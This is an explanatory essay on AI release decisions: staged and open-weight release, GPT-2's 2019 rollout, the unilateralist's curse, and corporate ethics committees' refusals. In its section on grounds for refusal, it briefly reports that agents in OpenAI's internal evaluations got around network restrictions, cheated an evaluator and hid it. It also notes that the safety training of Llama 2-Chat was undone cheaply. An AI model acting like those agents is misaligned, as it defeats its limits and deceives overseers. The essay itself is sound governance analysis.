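# Who may refuse to release an AI capability, and on what grounds

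## What it means to refuse a release, and who can do it

To refuse a release is to decide that some group of people will not get to use a capability of an AI system, such as cloning a voice from a short recording or finding security flaws in software. A refusal can be permanent, last for a set time, or hold until somebody meets a condition. Companies that develop AI systems make most of these decisions, but governments and customers make some too.

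Deciding whether to release an AI system is harder when the system works. A system that fails its safety tests or crashes too often to sell stays in the laboratory.

### How a capability reaches people

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. Everyone else needs the holder's permission, which developers usually widen in four steps.

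The first step is internal use, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reports that frontier companies, those with the most capable general-purpose models of the time, run new models in-house for weeks or months before a possible public release, sometimes with weaker safety filters than the public gets. A developer can also delay internal use. Anthropic held back an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview from wide use by its own staff for a 24-hour review, in case the model damaged the company's systems.

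The next step is limited release, in which the developer gives access only to a few chosen outsiders, such as security firms. General availability follows, when any customer who accepts the ordinary terms can use the model through an app or an API, which lets other software call the model. In both steps, the model normally stays on computers the developer controls. Last, the developer may publish the weights for anyone to download.

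The Chinese company Z.ai took its model GLM-5.3 through these steps in 2026. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners had access, in controlled environments. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that wider access and an API came next, followed by the weights once Z.ai had finished its safety evaluations. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the evaluation period as two weeks. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the safety organisation Concordia AI, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (repeated in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote the risk framework together, so neither is a disinterested source.

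Z.ai could have stopped at any step, but it could not have undone the last one. A company that hosts a model can monitor how people use it, limit the rate of requests, cut off abusers, improve the safeguards or shut the model down. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list these controls and point out that the developer loses all of them over each downloaded copy. The safety tests also lose much of their value, because they covered the original model and not the altered versions that other people make from it. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. A developer that regrets the release can do little beyond withdrawing its support. Partnership on AI, in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, warns developers that they cannot decommission the systems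 others have built on the weights.

Hosted and downloadable models differ slightly less sharply than this suggests. A user who obtained working attack code from a hosted model keeps the code after losing the account. The largest downloadable models still take serious hardware and skill to run or modify, which limits who can misuse them directly. Tse and colleagues grant this, but add that one well-equipped team can strip out the safeguards and pass the modified model on to people who could never have done the work themselves. They conclude that a downloadable model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. In their framework, the developer publishes the weights in the green zone, restricts or staggers access in the yellow zone, and suspends the release in the red zone.

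### Tests, sales and availability

People often confuse three questions that come up before any of these steps: what the tests showed, whether the product is ready to sell, and whether it should be available at all.

In standard risk management, engineers compare the risk they have measured with a limit they set beforehand. A risk below the limit permits a release but does not require one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) treats accepting the risk and deciding whether to deploy as separate matters. Anthropic, for example, judged the catastrophic risks of Mythos Preview to be low but still withheld the model from general availability, which its safety policy did not require.

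Company safety frameworks can leave no room for refusing a release. Ziosi and colleagues find that some developers set "do not release" as the outcome when a model reaches a dangerous capability, while others require stronger safeguards at each new level of capability. Under the second approach, some set of safeguards always permits the next release, so there is no obvious point at which anyone has to ask whether the model should be a product at all. Partnership on AI advises developers to decide in advance "when a model should not be released".

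An invented example illustrates the difference. A company builds an agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, to sign contracts for its users. Someone looking for a flat gives it a budget and a list of preferences, and the agent reads leases, bargains with landlords and signs the best offer. In 5,000 trial negotiations it never goes over budget, and lawyers who check a sample of the leases find fewer bad clauses than in leases that people signed for themselves. The agent is also cheap to run, the support staff know how it works, an insurer has agreed to cover it and several letting agencies want to buy it, so it is ready to sell.

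Then a reviewer objects that the other party takes a signature to mean a person has read and accepted the terms. If the agent signs a lease, a tenant may owe two years' rent under terms that nobody on her side has read, and the landlord cannot tell. The company decides not to release the signing feature.

Another 5,000 trials would not have changed the reviewer's mind, because her objection applies even when the agent makes no mistakes, but a different arrangement might. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents with a power of attorney, by which a person hands over control of her affairs only in writing, to a named person, within limits, and with the right to take it back. According to the paper, control handed to an agent today has none of these features. The company could build some of them in. It could also let the agent find and negotiate the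 lease but leave the signing to the tenant, which would mean refusing one capability and releasing the rest of the product.

The reviewer's objection is partly about a harm that the tests left out, and a sceptic will say that is all it is. If unread leases hurt tenants, the sceptic argues, the company should measure the harm and add it to the tests. The company would learn a good deal from a trial with real tenants. But the objection is also about what a signature is for and who may change that, and measuring error rates can't settle those questions. The sceptic's stronger reply is about who has the right to refuse, since plenty of adults would gladly accept the bargain and never gave the company authority to decide for them.

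### Kinds of power

People who object to a release hold very different powers. The table applies five of them to the contract-signing agent.

| Power | What the holder can do | With the contract-signing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Give an opinion that others may ignore | An ethics adviser writes a memo against the launch, and the head of product launches anyway |
| Delay | Hold the release for a limited time | A reviewer takes 30 days to study the leases, and the launch goes ahead on day 31 |
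| Attach conditions | Hold the release until the developer changes something | The launch waits until the tenant has to confirm each signature |
| Veto | Stop the release outright | The board says no, and no manager can reverse it |
| Withdraw | End access that people already have | A regulator orders the company to switch signing off after the launch |

An adviser, however senior, has no power to refuse a release, and neither does someone who can only ask for a delay. When Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who inside a company can halt a system, they exclude people who can only "recommend stopping" or "request a delay."

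In practice, the powers overlap. A condition that nobody can meet amounts to a veto, and a three-month delay can make a product fail if a rival launches in the second month. Advice has more influence when it is public. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Sweden's Lagrådet, a council of senior judges that examines bills before parliament votes. It cannot stop a bill, but its opinion is published alongside the text, so everyone can see when a government goes ahead despite objections. The power to withdraw depends almost entirely on the stage a release has reached, because it works on a hosted model but does very little once people have the weights.

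### Who holds the power

Developers have the most power to refuse a release because they hold the weights. During internal use, they are almost the only ones who can refuse. Stix and colleagues wrote in 2025 that governance of this step "appears absent", though that has since changed somewhat. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* explains that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now require frontier developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them. These reports inform officials but don't by themselves let them stop anything. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how internal use also lacks the public scrutiny that pushes companies to fix released products.

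Governments can forbid a release, require approval beforehand or order a model off the market, but only within their own jurisdiction. Toh and Jain would have independent evaluation bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, decide who gets access to which capabilities. In their comparison, developers can act fast, but nobody independent verifies their decisions, while regulators have the authority but tend to be slow and coarse. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, outside evaluators at most laboratories can currently ask, warn or publish, but they cannot stop a release.

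Customers are the least obvious of those who can refuse a release. A hospital or bank that uses someone else's AI system is a deployer, and it can decline a capability that is legal and on sale. Its refusal withholds the capability only from its own staff and the people it serves. Some deployers also claim the right to decide how they use a system once they have bought it, a claim central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

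### The grounds people give

The six recurring grounds for refusing a release are severe misuse, untrustworthy behaviour by the system itself, rights and ethics, illegality, national security, and the need to give others time to prepare. They require different evidence, and some stop applying over time.

The most familiar ground for refusing a release is the fear that someone will misuse the model to carry out a serious cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Analysts usually judge such cases by marginal risk, the harm a release would add to what existing tools already make possible. Tse and colleagues reason that the added risk is minimal if an equivalent tool is cheap and easy to get. The case for refusing on this ground therefore weakens whenever a competitor releases something similar. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases can create a large risk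 even if each adds only a small and apparently acceptable one.

An AI system can behave in untrustworthy ways without a malicious user. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, with no human directing the individual steps. Untrustworthy behaviour can therefore justify a refusal as early as internal use.

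The contract-signing agent was stopped on grounds of rights and ethics, which can apply even if the system works perfectly and nobody misuses it. Legal objections are narrower, since a company may have to withhold a feature in one country while selling it in a neighboring one. National security objections are hard for outsiders to assess because a government may keep its evidence secret.

Buying time is the only ground for refusal that is temporary by design. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, a few weeks' head start lets defenders repair them before attackers get the same tool. How long the head start can last depends on how quickly other developers catch up. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open-weight models lag by six months to a year. The lag can be far shorter for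 a particular skill. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software vulnerabilities, ahead of the American models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though it trailed both on a test of turning flaws into working attacks.

Money and reputation are often involved in a decision to refuse a release. Stix and colleagues expect that companies may increasingly withhold their best systems from outsiders for competitive gain, using them to speed up their own research. A developer that refuses public release on safety grounds but keeps using the model in-house gets the same advantage, whether or not it wanted it. Refusing can also bring publicity, because announcing that a model is too dangerous to release implies that it is powerful. Z.ai, for example, published GLM-5.3's hacking scores while it held back the weights. These benefits don't make the stated reason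 false, but they make it worth checking what the developer gave up by refusing.

### Whether a power to refuse is real

Plenty of companies say that someone can stop a launch. *Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026 by Rikard, Victor and Carl Rosenbacke and Martin McKee, contains a test for such statements. An adequate answer, in their view, has four parts:

- a named person with defined authority, whom others can later ask to explain the decision (a committee or a job title will not do);
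- the date on which the arrangement took effect or will take effect;
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that somebody has used, or has tested under independent observation, or else an honest admission that neither has happened.

If the contract company states only that "our ethics board reviews every launch," an outsider can't tell who can stop a launch or whether anyone has. The company could instead state that Maria Keller has been able to halt any launch since 3 March, and that she has reviewed 22 launches, changed six and stopped one, the signing feature. An outsider could check that. Rosenbacke and colleagues care more about the six changed launches than the one she stopped. Frequent stops may mean that the reviewer is vigilant or that the work she receives is poor.

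The test is a proposal by four authors, not an established standard. They call it a start rather than a regime, and the independent body they want to judge the answers does not exist. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, which gives them an interest in seeing the idea adopted. They draw much of their support from the examples of fifty older institutions, including referees, juries and bank supervisors, but they say these are illustrations, not evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI.

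The test also fits a company, where one executive can be responsible for a decision, better than a court or legislature, which holds its power as a body. It seems odd to rate a statute lower because no individual's name is attached to it. The test is even harder to apply to downloadable models because, as the paper concedes, once the weights are public there is no company in which to place an outside supervisor.

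Those who hold a real power may still fail to use it when it matters. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse. FINMA voiced concerns for years and used many of those powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

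## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, announced a new language model, GPT-2, and declined to release it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that the company trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. A user typed a few lines and GPT-2 continued them, sometimes coherently for more than a page. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, reproduces GPT-2's continuation of a made-up news story about unicorns in the Andes, to which the model added a biologist from the University of La Paz. The model also wrote about fires burning under water. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable.

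In 2019, AI researchers usually published a new model's weights along with the paper. OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 but released only a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), less than a tenth of the full model's 1.5 billion. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code.

### The decision

OpenAI said it staged the release because people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It admitted that it had little evidence of how likely such misuse was, and wrote of its decision, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today." It knew that other laboratories could build the same model, but hoped that holding back would limit how many did so at first and give researchers time to discuss what they should publish. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude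 Mythos*, describes this as general precaution, in contrast to Anthropic's 2026 decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, which had already found serious software flaws.

The announcement lists seven authors but does not identify who made the decision. A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said that staff tried the model throughout 2018 and grew more worried as it improved. People told him not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, while in an airport, he used the model to generate fake news about Theresa May and was startled by how good it had become.

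Cameron gave two further reasons. The first was symbolic. OpenAI wanted to change publication habits before the models became dangerous, even if doing so in 2019 looked like a joke. The announcement makes much the same case, calling the decision an experiment and predicting that safety concerns would grow. The second reason, which the announcement leaves out, was that OpenAI expected Google to release its work in the usual way and wanted to frame the subject first. Google's researchers had just listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a similar system.

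### Four stages in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months. It announced a staged release in May, when it published the second version of the model.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | Also published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, to help people build detectors |
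| August | 774 million | A template contract for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI's early posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

Four research groups, at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, agreed to study GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model to the public. OpenAI's final report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), summarises the standard contract. A partner had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it and could not publish without approval, which OpenAI could withhold only on safety grounds. OpenAI therefore had some control over the evidence about its own decision to withhold the model.

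### The evidence

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested whether people believed what GPT-2 wrote. In an early survey, they used articles that a person had picked from the model's output. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found these articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles.

Their follow-up no longer had a person choose among the outputs, because a large disinformation campaign would hardly have time for that. Each of the three larger versions generated 300 stories from the first sentence of a *Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray text such as advertisements. About 200 people per version, recruited online, each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10, which averaged 6.07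 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, though the full model produced more stories with very high scores. Some readers noticed errors but explained them away, and none of them suggested that the author might not be human.

OpenAI took the small gap between the top two scores as a reason to release the full model. The weakness of this marginal-risk argument is that it compares the full model with a version OpenAI had published three months earlier. The gap between the full model and the 355-million-parameter version was much larger. The survey also used a single news event, and nobody in the follow-up read a real article for comparison.

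OpenAI built a detector that distinguished the full model's text from human writing with about 95% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. In August the company had estimated that a detector would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy in practice. On a large site, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of human-written posts would flag 50,000 of every million. Simpler detectors did worse as the models grew. With the least restricted way of generating text, one detector's accuracy fell from 88% on the smallest version to 74% on the largest. Detectors also struggled with models that had been trained further on particular material. The Middlebury researchers did this with four sets of extremist writing and got consistent propaganda for each ideology. An existing detector missed most of that propaganda, but it almost never mislabelled human text, so even a few hits from one account would be good grounds for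 suspicion.

OpenAI also looked for actual misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. According to Solaiman and colleagues, it found some discussion of misuse, which they attribute to the press coverage and which had declined by mid-May. The people discussing misuse showed little technical skill, and OpenAI saw no code for carrying out their ideas. Solaiman and colleagues concede that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, and mention that several governments had experimented with the model.

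In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is reassuring about the smaller versions but much weaker evidence about the full model, which OpenAI had kept from the public throughout its search for misuse.

### The replications

By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. Most kept their copies private, and several laboratories withheld large models of their own. Two public replication attempts by students tested this practice of withholding models.

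Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June that he had built his own 1.5-billion-parameter version. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimates that the work took about 200 hours and cost him €600 to €800, on top of free computing time from a Google research programme. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. After speaking to OpenAI and other researchers, he decided to keep the model private, according to Georgetown University's CSET. His *Addendum* reports that the copy performed significantly worse than the original, so publishing it would have made little difference. He held it back mostly to show that researchers could respect one another's safety concerns before the stakes were high.

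Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, did publish the weights of their full-size copy, in August, shortly after OpenAI released its third version. The copy did about as well as the original on most of their tests. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues estimate that the computing, which Google again provided, cost about $50,000, and stress that neither student had worked on language models before. They reasoned that if they could do it, an overwhelming number of others could too, and that people who wanted to detect machine-written text would benefit from having the model.

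OpenAI refused to release the full model for nine months, but the public had access to something close to it after about six. Shevlane estimates that the staged release delayed a malicious actor looking to download a similar model by four to seven months, and calls it a partial success. By November other developers had published even larger models, so OpenAI was by then withholding its own largely as practice. It explained that it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case.

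### The criticism

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academic researchers had reacted mostly with hostility. Many thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was being secretive to get press attention. The technology site Packt Hub collected some of their tweets. Anima Anandkumar told OpenAI, "What you are doing is opposite of open", and accused it of spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing its work. Mark Riedl called the decision a "win-win-win" for the company because it had good work to show, could make that work look more important by withholding it, and got to talk about saving the world.

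The critics had a point about the science, since GPT-2 used known methods at a larger scale and only narrowly beat the previous record on one standard test of predicting Wikipedia text. But the quality of the text it could generate was new, and that capability worried OpenAI. Shevlane observes that a laboratory can hardly warn about a new capability without seeming to claim credit for a breakthrough, which makes honest warnings easy to dismiss as advertising. Cameron said OpenAI had expected a bad reception. Publicity and concern could both have been motives, and the public record does not show how much each mattered.

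The more practical complaint was that withholding the full model harmed open research. Scientists outside the four partner groups could not check OpenAI's results on it or look for risks the company had missed. OpenAI relied on the partnerships and published samples to address this, but Solaiman and colleagues admit that each contract took detailed negotiation and that the approach did not scale. Some researchers, including the developers of a similar model called GROVER, argued that releasing text generators helps defenders build detectors. OpenAI agreed that release had benefits, but replied that it also enables misuse and that detectors can fail.

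There was no agreed standard for staged release. OpenAI did not publish a threshold in advance for when the next version would be safe to release, and in its final report it called for "principled decision-making frameworks" because weighing harms and benefits beforehand had proved so hard. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, since testers picked by the developer may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) still found no standard time frame for a staged release.

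*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, defended OpenAI, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, returned to the question in 2024 and drew a comparison with financial markets, where an investor can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison (2024) highlights this comparison in *GPT-2 five years later* and adds that, by then, training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch cost around $20.

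### The unilateralist's curse

OpenAI could refuse only for itself. Once several groups can build the same model, it stays out of public hands only if all of them hold back, so the least worried group decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem. In its model, several people all want what is best for everyone, and any one of them can take an action alone. Each estimates the action's value with some random error. A harmful action still happens if even one person's estimate is too high, which becomes more likely as the number of people grows.

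Suppose five developers can each release a harmful system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases the system is about 41%. For N developers who each err with probability p, the chance of release is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p still at 10%, that chance rises to 65% for ten developers and 88% for twenty.

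By the same arithmetic, vetoes can often block good releases. If a good release needs the consent of five bodies, and each wrongly blocks it 10% of the time, at least one will block it 41% of the time. But vetoes also protect strongly against harmful releases. If each body wrongly approves a harmful system 10% of the time, all five will approve it only once in 100,000 cases. Whether a society should want many vetoes depends on how much worse a harmful release is than the loss of a good one, which the formula doesn't determine.

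It also leaves open whether a given release is harmful. Gokaslan and Cohen look reckless if the full GPT-2 was dangerous, but if it was harmless, they corrected an overcautious refusal. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more generally.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should talk to each other, defer to the group, or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of their model, a person deciding alone should act whenever the estimated value is above zero, but if four people are deciding, each should act only if it is above 1, the size of the typical error in an estimate. Leahy's change of mind is a good example of people in this position talking to each other. But developers must know who else is in the same position, and OpenAI reported that it was largely unable to find out how far other groups had got with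 their replications.

The 41% figure depends heavily on the developers' errors being independent, but developers who read the same papers and run the same tests tend to make the same mistakes. The chance of a harmful release would be 10% if all five always erred together and 50% if no two ever erred at once. Developers also react to one another. Leahy held back partly out of respect for OpenAI's concerns, while Gokaslan and Cohen cited other replications as a reason to publish.

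Shared errors help in the five-developer case, but they weaken the protection of vetoes. If five reviewers rely on the same flawed test report, they will all approve the same harmful system, and the chance that it gets through rises from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

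## Company ethics committees that refused working products

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 did not identify who had decided to withhold it. Some larger companies had already given such decisions to standing committees: Microsoft in 2017, and Google and IBM in 2018. Reuters described the committees' work in a September 2021 investigation, which Claims Journal (2021) republished. The reporters interviewed the companies' heads of AI ethics, so the article covers refusals that the companies were willing to discuss.

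Google's cloud division, which rents out computing power and AI tools, had two committees, nicknamed Lemonaid and Iced Tea. Lemonaid reviewed deals with customers and Iced Tea reviewed products. Engineers, managers and social scientists sat on both, according to Fortune (2022). The hardest cases went to a company-wide panel, the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC).

| Committee | Members, as Reuters described them | A decision it made |
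|---|---|---|
| Lemonaid, Google Cloud | About 20 managers, social scientists and engineers | Declined a lending project by unanimous vote, October 2020 |
| ATRC, Google | More than a dozen top executives and engineers | Held back new services that read emotions, 2020 |
| Sensitive Uses panel, Microsoft | Specialists in fields such as human rights, data science and engineering | Approved voice imitation with restrictions, February 2021, after more than two years |
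| AI Ethics Board, IBM | About 20 department leaders | Declined to adapt face recognition for a client, early in the COVID-19 pandemic |

### The lending project

In September 2020 a financial firm asked Google Cloud to help it decide whom to lend money to, because it believed AI could judge borrowers better than other methods. Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold in it. Banks such as HSBC and Deutsche Bank were already Google Cloud customers.

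Lemonaid discussed the project for weeks and then voted against it. A credit model learns from past lending records, so if lenders unfairly turned down black applicants, the model can learn to do the same. Removing race from the data doesn't reliably help, because a postcode or work history can stand in for it. The committee had rejected three similar proposals over the previous year, including one from a credit card company. This time it also decided to decline all deals related to creditworthiness until research on unfair bias had advanced enough. Tracy Pizzo Frey, who sat on both Cloud committees, and her counterpart in sales had both wanted a broader ruling.

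Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) traces the decision further back. In 2019 Cloud's product committee considered a creditworthiness product of its own. It concluded that, with the technology and data of the time, such a product could harm people unequally by race and gender, in conflict with the company's principle against unfair bias. It reaffirmed this in mid-2020. Google describes the deal committee as four senior executives who must all agree, so any one of them could block a deal, although the committee could also pass a case upwards. Reuters counted 20 people, who may include staff who advise the four.

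Nobody built the lending system, so the committee refused a profitable project more than a finished product. It predicted that the system would be biased but did not measure how biased. The refusal also left the lender with its existing methods, which might have been just as unfair. Google hoped that AI would one day widen access to credit.

The pause was still in force in late 2021. Google Cloud now sells AI for other parts of the lending process. The company reports on its customer page *Lloyds Banking Group* that its platform cut the income check in the bank's mortgage applications from days to seconds. Checking a borrower's income is different from predicting whether she will repay, so the company can consistently sell AI for the first and not the second, but much depends on which uses it decides to rule out.

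### Emotion analysis

Since 2015 Google had sold a service that sorted photographs of people by four expressions: joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. In 2020 the ATRC held back new services of this kind, partly because people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. Iced Tea blocked 13 planned additions, including embarrassment and contentment. In 2021 it also reviewed the original four and considered replacing them with a system that would report a frown or a smile without interpreting it.

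On 21 June 2022, Microsoft stopped offering new customers the features of its Face service that inferred emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. Microsoft (2022) said experts had raised concerns about privacy, the lack of scientific agreement on what "emotions" are, and whether the inferences hold across regions and populations. The team responsible for the service added that customers could use such predictions to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services.

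The dispute was partly about whether these products worked. Software can detect a smile very accurately, but a person may smile out of politeness or nerves, and better smile detection won't show why. Part of the case against emotion analysis is therefore that the product doesn't do what its name implies. Better science could in principle fix that, but it would not resolve the worry about discrimination, and more accurate emotion reading would make the privacy problem worse.

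Microsoft kept the withdrawn capabilities for controlled uses that help people with disabilities, such as its app Seeing AI. The scientific objection alone can't easily justify this exception, since a guess about someone's feelings is no more reliable when a disabled person receives it. The exception makes more sense if the withdrawal was meant to prevent misuse, because Microsoft controls what its own app does with the guess. EU law has since banned some uses of emotion recognition.

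### Face recognition

In a blog post mostly about screening for diabetic eye disease in Asia, Google announced that, "unlike some other companies", Google Cloud would not offer a general-purpose face recognition service before "working through important technology and policy questions". Google wrote that the technology could help find missing persons but needed safeguards against abuse. Engadget's *Google pledges to hold off on selling facial recognition technology* (2018) reported the statement on 13 December 2018.

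Google Cloud's product reviewers proposed the refusal, and the ATRC affirmed it and advised the team to build narrower tools instead. After several years of work, and with the ATRC's approval, Google released a tightly restricted service that recognises celebrities. In 2021 it still cited the wider refusal as an example of a tough decision. When Google announced the refusal, it did not list the questions that needed answers or explain who would decide when they were settled, so outsiders could not tell when the refusal should end.

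IBM rejected a client's request to adapt face recognition to spot fevers and face coverings. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer and co-chair of its ethics board, told Reuters that the board thought manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on privacy, because nobody would keep photographs for an AI database. Within about six months, IBM announced that it was discontinuing its face recognition service.

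Microsoft kept selling face recognition, but only to customers it had approved. From June 2022, new customers had to apply and describe their intended use, and existing customers had a year to get approval or lose access. Simpler functions, such as finding a face in a picture or detecting glasses, stayed open to everyone. The company modelled these controls on the ones it had designed for synthetic voices.

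### Microsoft's limits on voice imitation

Microsoft's Custom Neural Voice creates a synthetic voice that sounds nearly identical to a real person's. AT&T used it for a talking Bugs Bunny in a store, and the insurer Progressive used it online to speak to customers in the voice of Flo, the character in its advertisements. The technology could also restore speech to people with impairments, or fake a politician's words. An internal assessment that Microsoft summarised in a slide presentation warned of new kinds of fraud, impersonation and deception, and called for policies to restrict some uses and allow others.

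Microsoft's Sensitive Uses panel debated the product for more than two years and consulted Brad Smith, the company's president. It then approved a full release on condition that Microsoft verify the speaker's consent and that a team with specially trained staff approve purchases. Microsoft also published a list of acceptable uses and built in technical checks that the speaker was taking part. The panel only delayed the product and attached conditions, though Reuters grouped this case with the vetoes.

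### OpenAI's Voice Engine

OpenAI faced a similar choice with Voice Engine, a small model that copies a voice from a 15-second recording. It developed the model in late 2022, used it to produce the preset voices in ChatGPT, and began testing voice copying privately with a few partners in late 2023. On 29 March 2024, OpenAI announced in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* that it would preview the model but not release it widely.

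The stated ground was the risk of misuse, particularly in elections. That January, thousands of voters had received calls from an AI imitation of President Biden just before New Hampshire's presidential primary, and Fortune (2024) reported that the authorities were investigating.

The partners had found good uses for the model. Doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute in Rhode Island used it to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, working from the audio of a video she had made for a school project. Dimagi, which builds tools for community health workers, used it to give them spoken feedback in languages including Swahili. OpenAI required partners to get the original speaker's explicit consent and to tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and did not allow them to let individual users create their own voices. It also watermarked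 the audio to make it traceable.

OpenAI set two conditions for the wide release of voice copying by any developer. The service should verify that the original speaker was knowingly taking part, and a "no-go voice list" should block voices too similar to those of prominent people. To help society prepare, OpenAI also urged banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, and called for policies to protect people's voices, public education about deceptive AI content, and better ways to trace where recordings come from. OpenAI could meet the first two conditions itself, but the other steps depended on others, and it gave no date or measure for when they would have done enough.

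In June 2024, OpenAI was still undecided about deploying Voice Engine widely (*Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, 2024). More than a year after OpenAI announced Voice Engine, BGR noted that it remained unreleased.

OpenAI has since lifted part of the refusal. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, announced "broader access" to Custom Voices, a service that copies a voice from a recording, though still only for "eligible customers". In September 2026, OpenAI extended custom voices to a new model that can listen and speak at the same time (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*). Custom Voices offers the capability OpenAI held back in 2024, but outsiders can't tell whether the underlying model is the same, because neither Salama's post nor OpenAI's developer guide uses the name Voice Engine.

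As of October 2026, a customer who wanted to copy a voice had to go through OpenAI's sales team. The speaker had to read out a fixed sentence of consent, and OpenAI rejected the request if the voice in the sample didn't match the consent recording. Each organisation could create at most 20 voices this way. Any API customer could create a voice from a written description, such as "a calm, reassuring adult voice", without a recording of a real person.

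The consent recording largely meets OpenAI's first condition. A fraudster could still try to fake the recording by using another company's software to generate the sentence in the victim's voice, which is a good reason to screen customers as well. The developer guide does not mention a no-go list. OpenAI asks developers who describe a voice in words not to request an imitation of a named person, but this rule does not detect violations, as the list was supposed to do.

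Other companies did not wait for these conditions. Start-ups were already selling voice cloning, some to the general public, when OpenAI announced its refusal. Elon Musk's xAI now lets US customers outside Illinois upload a voice sample and use the copy immediately. Microsoft writes in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) that AI has made convincing fake voices easier to produce and that criminals use it for fraud and impersonation at scale. This is another example of the unilateralist's curse. OpenAI kept its own model away from most potential abusers, but people who wanted to clone a voice could use another company's. It is hard to know how much fraud the refusal prevented.

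### Whether the committees are independent

Rights activists told Reuters that companies alone should not make decisions with such broad consequences. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe said ethics committees could be the best solution if they became transparent and independent, but added, "I don't think it's realistic."

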